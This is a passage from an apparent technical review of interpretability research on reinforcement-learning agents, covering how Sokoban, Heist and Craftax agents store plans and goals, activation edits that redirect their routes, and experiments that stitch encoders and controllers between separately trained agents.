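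In the second layer, these probes reached F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. A probe on the raw contents of the same square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. That baseline is easy to beat, since an empty square looks the same whether or not a box will cross it. When both probes could see a 3 × 3 patch, the scores were 0.93 to 0.94 for the layer and 0.40 to 0.42 for the raw board. Probes for the player's future steps scored a little lower, at 0.80 to 0.84 in the third layer.

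The researchers then used the probes to change the plan. They chose a square and the answer they wanted there, and added the probe's weight vector for that answer to the memory at that square. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which the player could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. They added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

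| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's path, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. The trained vectors still worked much better, and the agent went on to finish the level, so the edits changed its route without seriously impairing its play.

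The researchers also trained probes on a whole layer of the same agent at once, to predict the player's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square ones but did only modestly better than probes on the raw board. The agent stores its plan by place ("from this square, go left") and not by time ("in three steps, go left"). To predict the action at a given step, a probe would have to select the direction stored at the square where the player will be, which a linear probe can't do. The direction probes in the Heist table also read whole layers, so their middling scores in the convolutional layers don't rule out that those layers hold the full route, square by square.

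### From a stored plan to the next move

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels in the three layers of another Sokoban agent of the same design. They found that many individual channels, which they call path channels, stand for a direction, so probes are not necessary. If the "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box right from there.

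To test the labels, the researchers edited each group of channels on 10,000 moves and counted how often they could make the agent take a different action they chose.

| Channels | Number | What an active square means | Successful edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in this direction | 86.3 |
| Player movement | 10 | The player will leave this square in this direction | 53.2 |
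| Next action, local | 4 | The player is here and moves this way next | 98.9 |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The player moves this way next (active everywhere) | 99.7 |

The score for player movement is low partly because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. Linear probes from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study of the same network, did worse on the same test, scoring 82.5 per cent for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the player. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Of the remaining 58 channels, 29 combine several directions, eight mostly mark targets and 21 have no clear meaning.

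The table also shows the order of the computation. The network copies the box plan into the player's plan, shifted by one square, because the player has to stand above a box to push it down. The local next-action channels then pick out the entry at the player's square. A pooling step spreads that entry over the whole board, and the dense part takes it as input. The move is already explicit by then, with one channel for each of the four actions.

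A linear probe with 135 parameters could stand in for the dense part, which has about 0.8 million weights, with 77.9 per cent accuracy. The dense part may contribute some of the remaining 22 per cent, or the probe may just be too crude. Either way, most of what the Heist study assigns to fc1 and fc2 happens in this network's convolutional layers.

### Growing and pruning a route

The same researchers also explain how the route forms in the path channels. Filters that respond to boxes and targets start it by activating squares next to these objects. Other filters, called plan extension kernels, then lengthen it. A forward kernel passes an active "right" to the next square on the right, and a backward kernel passes it to the left, so the route grows from the box and the target at the same time. Weaker kernels connect one direction to another, which allows the route to turn.

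A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. A row of six squares has a box in square 1 and the target in square 6. The example follows only the channel for "box right", which starts active at square 1, where the box is, and at square 5, from which a push would land the box on the target. In each round, every square adds the values of its left neighbour (the forward kernel) and its right neighbour (the backward kernel) to its own, and the result is limited to the range −2 to 1. The target is fixed at 0, so the route stops there. In a second version, square 4 is a wall with a fixed value of −2.

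| Round | No wall, squares 1 to 6 | Wall in square 4, squares 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, −2 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, −2 |
| 3 | no change | 1, −1, −2 |
| 4 | no change | 0, −2, −2 |
| 5 | no change | −2, −2, −2 |

Without the wall, the two ends meet in square 3 after two rounds, and the network has a plan of five pushes to the right. Growing the plan from the box alone would have taken four rounds. With the wall, the route first reaches square 2, but the negative value then travels back along it and has cancelled the push from square 1 by round 5.

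If the row underneath were free, the "box down" channel would also have been active at square 1, as the start of a route around the wall. In the real network, channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, and the strongest one dominates. Once the "right" activation has collapsed, "down" can become dominant. The network has then in effect backtracked from a dead end, using the same kernels that extended the plan into it.

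Several experiments support this description. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the negative values at walls to be positive in one level, the agent planned a route through the wall. Over 512 levels, the same edit stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases for channels that hold distant moves, but in only 48.9 per cent for channels that hold imminent ones. When they cut the connections between "down" and "right", two equally good routes stayed active together. On boards much larger than those in training, routes faded. When they multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, the agent could solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, where it had previously failed beyond 15 × 15.

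Because the plan grows at a limited speed, long routes should take longer to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* found this in levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the player needs later. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two extra steps when it was ten squares long and three when it was fourteen.

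It is hard to find a separate stage in which this agent identifies its target. The network marks all the targets and matches a box to one of them when the routes connect. In some levels, the agent changes which target it plans to use while the plan is still forming. Taufeeque and colleagues showed how much the choice depends on which route connects first by giving the network two half-finished routes, with lengths of 13 and 7. The agent took the longer route when both were two squares short of the target, but took the shorter one when the longer had three squares to go and the shorter had two. The agent therefore settles on a target by finding a route, whereas in the two-stage account it chooses the target first.

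The same kinds of channels and kernels appear in four more agents with different random starting weights, so the result isn't specific to one network. The explanation is still incomplete, because it doesn't show how the agent decides when to switch between boxes or why small changes to an obstacle sometimes alter the plan.

### What moves the boundary

Sokoban differs from Heist in many ways, so comparing the two agents can't show which difference matters. A better comparison uses different networks on the same game. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* includes four Sokoban agents, one of which is an ordinary residual network with no memory.

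| Agent | Passes per move | Box plans clearest in | Player's moves clearest in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 recurrent layer | 9 | the only layer | the only layer |
| 3 recurrent layers | 3 | layer 2, but strong in all | layers 2 and 3, but strong in all |
| 9 recurrent layers | 1 | layers 6 to 8 | layers 8 and 9 |
| 24 residual blocks | 1 | about block 10 | about block 16 |

In the two deep networks, plans for the boxes become readable before plans for the player, again as expected. The depths at which this happens differ between the networks, but are always within the convolutional part. The agent with a single layer is recurrent and applies the same filters repeatedly, so its stages follow each other in time rather than across layers. The first and third agents were trained for 100 million steps and the others for 250 million, but this difference seems unlikely to explain the pattern.

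Each convolution with a 3 × 3 filter carries information one square further, so the number of convolutions limits how far a route can grow. The residual Sokoban agent has 48 convolutions in its blocks, enough to trace a long route. The Heist agent has five, and in the CoinRun version of that design the third detects objects, which leaves two before the dense layers. Pooling lets each later filter take in more of the screen, but two steps are still not many for finding a way through a maze. Some of the Heist agent's route-finding may have ended up in the dense layers because too few convolutions were left to do it.

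The size of the dense part pulls in the same direction. The Heist agent has two hidden dense layers. The baseline Procgen agent in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) flattens the output of its convolutions, reduces it to 256 numbers and computes the action probabilities from those. In the usual form of this design, the logit for action a is

zₐ = cₐ + Σⱼ vₐⱼ max(0, bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢhᵢ),

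where h is the output of the convolutions and the other letters are learned weights. Each of the 256 units adds up evidence and cuts off negative totals, and the logit adds up the units. Such a network can combine votes for "up" and "right" easily. Following a winding corridor in that one step would be much harder, so it makes sense for a standard agent to have directions ready before the dense part begins.

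Residual connections also make the boundary less clear, because they let a rough plan appear early and improve over many layers. Edits to the 24-block agent worked very well in the first block, although probes decoded the plan more accurately in later blocks. The researchers suggest that the agent forms a rough plan in the first block and refines it afterwards. In a network like this, the plan may not come from a single layer.

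The five-convolution network began as one with 12 convolutions. (The standard network has 15 by the count used for the Maze agents; the figure of 12 probably omits the first convolution in each of its three sequences.) Of all the changes, reducing the number of convolutions seemed to make the most difference. It concentrated object-identifying features in one layer, conv2b, whereas the larger network had spread them over several layers and mixed them with features that were harder to interpret.

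A fairly clean division between layers in the Heist agent may therefore partly result from this simplified design, and a standard agent trained on the same game could well have a less clean division. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) similarly concludes that the interpretability of recurrent agents depended significantly on choices such as recurrence, pruning and extra training objectives.

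Agents trained on more levels also had more features that made sense to researchers. The CoinRun designers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number of levels, and two researchers judged how many of eight features in each agent made sense. Averaged over agents and judges, the share of features that made sense rose from 20 per cent with 100 levels to 84 per cent with 100,000. The share of new levels that the agents completed rose from about 63 to 99 per cent. With only 100 levels, the features tended to pick out irrelevant background objects, apparently because the agent had memorised how long each level lasts. The judgements were subjective, and the judges could sometimes guess which agent they were looking at, so the exact percentages for the features don't mean much.

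The designers propose that clear features form at the level where the training data varies. CoinRun varies the layout of objects, and the clear features found there are object detectors. If that is right, Heist should produce good detectors for keys and locks, whose positions vary, but is less likely to produce a separate signal for the current target, because the order of the keys never changes. The direction channels in Maze might likewise depend on its regular layout. Every square with two even coordinates is open and every square with two odd coordinates is wall, so on any other open square the mouse can move along only one axis. The experimenter who found channel 121 wondered whether "go up" would be as distinct in a less orderly maze.

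The kind of plan an agent forms can depend on the game. A three-layer recurrent agent trained on a small version of Pac-Man showed little sign of a plan for the whole episode, but the researchers could read from the network which squares it would visit in the next 16 steps. They regard this result as preliminary, and it needs a fresh test because they tried several properties before finding one that worked.

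### A language model before and after it reasons

The balance between goal and action can also shift over time within a single layer. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text grid and had it walk to a goal square, reasoning in words before each move. They recorded its activations just before and just after the reasoning.

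A small neural probe applied to the middle of the network identified what was in each square with about 75 per cent accuracy before the reasoning and 60 per cent after it. A linear probe did much worse (39.1 per cent against 75.7 per cent on 11 × 11 grids), so most of the map was not encoded linearly. But the next action was easier to decode after the reasoning, when a decoder got it right 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent before and 25 per cent for guessing. Plans of five or more steps were easier to decode before the reasoning, though even then the decoder got all of the first five steps right in only 7.3 per cent of cases.

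These opposite trends don't mark a boundary between layers, though they resemble the Heist table, where the target becomes less clear as the direction becomes clearer. Some of the rise is unsurprising, because the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning. Arghal and colleagues also replaced activations with ones from grids where the player or goal was elsewhere. Editing single layers at the positions they had probed had no effect. The model's choice of action changed only when they edited every layer at once, and only at the grid positions or the position just before the action.

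## Exchanging parts between agents

If one part of an agent identifies the target and another part moves towards it, an experimenter should be able to combine these parts from different agents into a new agent that works. Researchers call this stitching. The encoder is the part that turns images into features, and the controller is the part that turns features into actions. Stitching is much less likely to produce a working agent by accident than a broken one.

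### Why parts that do the same job may not fit

Suppose an encoder reduces each frame to two features, and the target is 3 squares to the right of the player and 1 square up. Agent A's encoder outputs (3, 1), the distance right and the distance up. Agent A's controller moves the player along the axis with the larger distance, so the player goes right.

Agent B learned the same skill from different random starting weights. Its encoder outputs (−1, 3), which is the same point rotated by 90 degrees. Its controller learned to treat the second number as the distance right and the first, with its sign reversed, as the distance up, so Agent B also goes right.

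If an experimenter connects A's encoder to B's controller, the controller receives (3, 1), treats it as 1 square right and 3 squares down, and moves the player down. The exchange fails even though both agents fully separate finding the target from moving towards it. It works only if the experimenter first rotates A's output by turning each (x, y) into (−y, x). A failed exchange is therefore evidence against separation only if the experimenter has first tried to convert one agent's features into the other's.

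Real encoders have hundreds of features, and training doesn't fix what each one stands for. Shuffling the units of a dense layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the agent's behavior. Jian, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Perception Stitching* that the features of separately trained encoders in robot agents differ roughly by a rotation, reflection, rescaling and shift, so a fairly simple conversion may be enough to exchange parts between agents.

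### Describing a frame by what it resembles

One way round the problem is to describe each frame by its similarity to a set of reference frames, called anchors. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *R3L*, applied this method, known as relative representations, to agents that learn from images. If x is the encoding of the current frame and a₁ to a_d are the encodings of the anchors, the controller receives

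z = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_d)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two encodings. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Rotating every encoding leaves these angles unchanged. In the example above, suppose one anchor has the target one square to the right and another has it one square up. A encodes them as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and B encodes them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The frame with the target 3 squares right and 1 up then has cosines of 0.95 and 0.32 with these anchors in both agents, so either controller could work with either encoder.

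The cosines discard the length of x, so a target 6 squares right and 2 up would get the same description as one 3 right and 1 up. If the Heist agent encodes its target in the level of activation, as the Heist study proposes, the cosines would remove any part of that signal that scales all the features together.

The anchors for the two encoders have to depict the same situations. Ricciardi and colleagues either recoloured recorded frames or replayed the same actions in two versions of the game. The controller also has to learn from the cosines from the start, while the anchors' encodings shift as the encoder learns. The method steadies these encodings with a running average. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes a version in which each update keeps 99.9 per cent of the old average.

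### Converting one agent's features into another's

Relative representations don't work with agents that have already trained in the usual way. For those, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, use a method called SAPS. It takes paired frames, encodes one of each pair with each agent's encoder, and fits a conversion

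τ(x) = Rx + b

that brings the first agent's encodings close to the second's. R is a matrix, which can rotate the features, and b is a constant shift. The fit uses no rewards or actions, and neither agent trains any further.

Ricciardi and colleagues tested both methods in CarRacing, where the agent sees a car from above and earns reward for progress along a randomly generated track. They changed the grass from green to red or blue, or moved the camera further away. They also created three new tasks. In "slow", the agent loses 100 points for exceeding a speed limit. "Scrambled" changes the order of the five actions, and "no idle" removes the option of doing nothing.

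The table gives average scores for encoders trained and tested on red grass. The second column gives the scores of complete, ordinary agents under the controller's training conditions.

| Controller trained on | Ordinary agent | Joined directly | R3L | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red grass, different random start | 854 | 43 | 776 | 807 |
| Green grass | 829 | 157 | 810 | 859 |
| Blue grass | 852 | 22 | 803 | 809 |
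| Green grass, slow | 996 | 83 | 476 | 824 |
| Green grass, scrambled | 879 | 138 | 790 | 838 |
| Green grass, no idle | 889 | 252 | 817 | 853 |

As the rotation example suggests, joining the parts directly fails even in the top row, where the agents differ only in their random start. With a conversion, most agents built from exchanged parts drive about as well as ordinary ones. Across all the combinations in the study, direct joining scored between −49 and 351, R3L between 268 and 828, and SAPS between 626 and 859. The encodings of matching frames had an average cosine similarity of about 0.23 to 0.30 before alignment and 0.92 to 0.99 after it.

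The weaker results have different causes. R3L's low score on the slow task comes partly from training, since its complete agents scored only 624 there. The distant camera lowered SAPS scores to between 626 and 762, while ordinary agents with that camera scored 872. Training on several colours didn't make parts interchangeable. An agent that had seen green, red and yellow grass scored only 158 on blue, and agents assembled with its parts scored between −67 and 13.

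SAPS did much worse in LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft gently. Ordinary agents scored 221 with a white background and 192 with a red one. Agents combining parts trained under the same gravity scored between 8 and 52 with SAPS, and between −444 and −390 when the parts were joined directly. When the controllers came from agents trained under weaker gravity, the combined agents scored −242 and −204 with SAPS, hardly better than the −276 and −271 from direct joining.

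Ricciardi and colleagues attribute the low averages mainly to a few very bad combinations. But under the original gravity the standard deviations were only 44 to 61 points, so most combinations probably scored low. They also suggest that landing is sensitive to small mismatches between features. This seems plausible, because a slight error near the ground can cause a crash, while a car on a track can correct its course.

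R3L showed a similar weakness in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Its complete agents scored 20 or 21, but its agents with exchanged parts averaged between −7 and 8, with standard deviations of 17 to 20. The largest possible standard deviation on this scale is 21, so most games must have ended in heavy wins or heavy losses. Poor averages like these show that the conversion often fails, but the agents may still have separate parts.

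### What an exchange shows about the boundary

The CarRacing exchanges succeed at the same boundary that the Heist study proposes, between the last convolutional layer and the first dense one. But Ricciardi and colleagues chose that cut mainly for convenience, because R3L encodes each frame separately before combining several frames for the controller. They wanted to save training time, and four agents trained in 13 hours supplied the parts for 16 combinations of appearance and task. Training an agent for each combination would have taken 52 hours.

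A good score at one cut doesn't show that the network has a natural boundary there. In image classifiers, *Model Stitching* (2023) found that exchanges also worked between layers at different depths, with a trained conversion between them. An encoder would also pass the test if its last convolutional layer already held signals for directions such as "up" and "right", like those in the Maze agent, because another agent's controller could use them after a suitable conversion. CarRacing can't show very well whether an encoder represents the bend or the steering direction, because a bend to the left and the need to steer left nearly always occur together.

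*LCLA* (2026) describes a navigation agent whose encoder must supply this kind of information by design. The researchers first trained an expert on facts such as the direction of the goal and the distance to obstacles. They then froze the expert and trained a new encoder to produce its internal features from a camera image and a written instruction. The expert's action head works with the new encoder, which has to infer where the goal is.

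The way researchers fit the conversion matters too. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to classify grey handwritten digits. They used a small conversion layer to join the early layers of the colour network to the later layers of the digit network, and trained only that layer to classify the colours. The joined network reached 100 per cent accuracy at every layer they tried, although the patches contained no digits. The conversion only had to turn each colour into activations that the later layers would label as a particular digit. Clusters of random numbers worked as well as the colour features.

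*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) similarly found that conversions trained on a task can score well while pushing the receiving network far off-distribution. SAPS is safer here because it matches features directly and never optimises the score. But direct matching can still equate two properties that always occur together. On ordinary Heist levels, for example, a conversion could turn a signal that the blue key is present into a signal that the blue key is the target.

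### Whether the goal comes with the controller

Changing the grass tests perception, because the task stays the same and only the encoder must adapt to a new appearance. Finding out which part holds the goal requires exchanging parts between agents with different goals. Of the three new CarRacing tasks, only "slow" changes what earns reward. The other two change which actions are available or how they are numbered, so a controller could handle them by rearranging its outputs.

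On the slow task, SAPS scored between 746 and 824 with encoders from agents trained without a speed limit. Agents lose 100 points for exceeding the limit, so the combined agents must mostly have kept to it. This suggests that the encoder supplies information about the road and the car, while the preference for driving slowly comes from the controller.

However, the conversion could also carry the goal. Suppose each encoder outputs its agent's target speed minus the car's actual speed, v. The ordinary encoder outputs 80 − v (80 is an invented figure) and the slow agent's encoder outputs 35 − v, so each encoder's output includes its agent's goal. But the fitted conversion can subtract 45 through its constant b, so the slow controller receives the input it needs and the exchange succeeds.

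*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a conversion cannot add information that the sending encoder lacks. If the encoder has discarded the position of a key, for example, no conversion can recover it. This doesn't rule out the speed example, because a fixed speed limit is the same on every frame and so isn't information about the frame.

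Freezing an encoder and training a new controller on it avoids the conversion. *RAIL* (2026) does this in three environments with a teacher and a student that receive different observations. After the two had learned one task, the researchers froze both encoders and trained a new policy for a second task from the teacher's observations alone. The student then did almost as well as when the whole system learned the second task from scratch. The encoders had therefore kept what the second task required. They may also have computed the first task's goal, since a new policy can learn to ignore it. *UniLatent* (2026) trains one encoder to match another's features on paired images of different robots. This again tests a change of appearance more than a change of goal.

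Neither R3L nor SAPS exchanges parts between agents that pursue different objects. An experimenter could do this in Heist by training one agent to collect the keys in the order blue, green, red and another in the order red, green, blue, then joining the first agent's encoder to the second agent's controller. The combined agent should go to the blue key first if the encoder chooses the target, as in the two-stage account, and to the red key first if the controller does.

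The experimenter should fit the conversion only on levels with at most one key left, where both agents have the same target. If it were fitted on levels with all three keys, it would learn to turn the first agent's features into the second agent's, including the second agent's choice of the red key. A conversion fitted on such simple frames might not work on fuller ones, so the experimenter would first have to check that it does between two agents with the same order. Repeating the exchange at every layer would then help to locate the choice, because the new agent should follow the controller's order if the cut comes before the choice and the encoder's order if it comes after.

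### Moving a goal by moving weights

An experimenter can also exchange individual weights instead of whole layers. The Craftax experimenter tried this after the probes failed to redirect the agent. This exchange avoids the problem of rotated features because the new weights come from a retrained copy of the same agent.

The experimenter trained copies of the original agent for another 50 million steps, each with a different reward. One copy, for example, earned reward only for killing cows, and others only for making torches, gathering coal or placing stone on water. A strong penalty kept the weights close to their original values. The experimenter then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent and measured the reward it earned over 1,000 episodes.

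Transplanting 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent, was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new goal as the retrained copy. Transplanting the weights for two goals together, and averaging them where the sets overlapped, mostly made the agent pursue both.

When the experimenter repeated the retraining for one goal with five random seeds, the five sets of most-changed weights had many weights in common. Five sets of 25,000 weights chosen at random from 5 million would have, on average, only 0.00002 weights in common. The sets for related goals, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, also overlapped considerably.

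Random sets are a weak baseline, though, because some weights may change a lot whatever the new reward is. A more informative comparison is between repeated runs for one goal and runs for unrelated goals. Also, all the copies came from the same agent, so the overlap between seeds doesn't show that separately trained agents store a goal in the same weights.

The experimenter concludes that the agent has goal-specific reflexes that retraining can strengthen or weaken. Each goal had its own small set of weights, with some sharing between similar goals. If the agent had a general slot for its current goal, the same small set should have been able to direct it towards any goal. Most of the new rewards were for things the agent already did in ordinary play. Gathering coal takes several steps, including making a pickaxe, but the agent had already learned those steps, so a stronger response to coal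 might be all it needed. The experimenter leaves open whether the weights evaluate goals in some richer way, but doubts that they involve long-term planning.

Weights that are sufficient to change a goal need not be where the agent originally computed it. Suppose an agent sees a cow and a tree, and its drive towards each is the product of an early weight and a later weight:

| | Early weight | Later weight | Drive |
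|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cow, after retraining | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The original agent's early weights are equal, so its preference for the tree comes from its later weights. Retraining triples the early weight for the cow, and transplanting that one weight makes the original agent go for the cow, even though its old preference came from the later layer. Tripling the later weight for the cow would have had the same effect. Which weight changes most depends on how the training algorithm reaches the new reward, not on where the old preference was.

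The Craftax agent is a transformer, so it has no boundary between convolutional and dense layers to test. In Heist, an experimenter could retrain two copies of the agent, changing only the convolutional layers in one and only the dense layers in the other, and reward both for taking the green key first. If both copies learned the new order, the retraining would not show which layers determined the original agent's choice of target.
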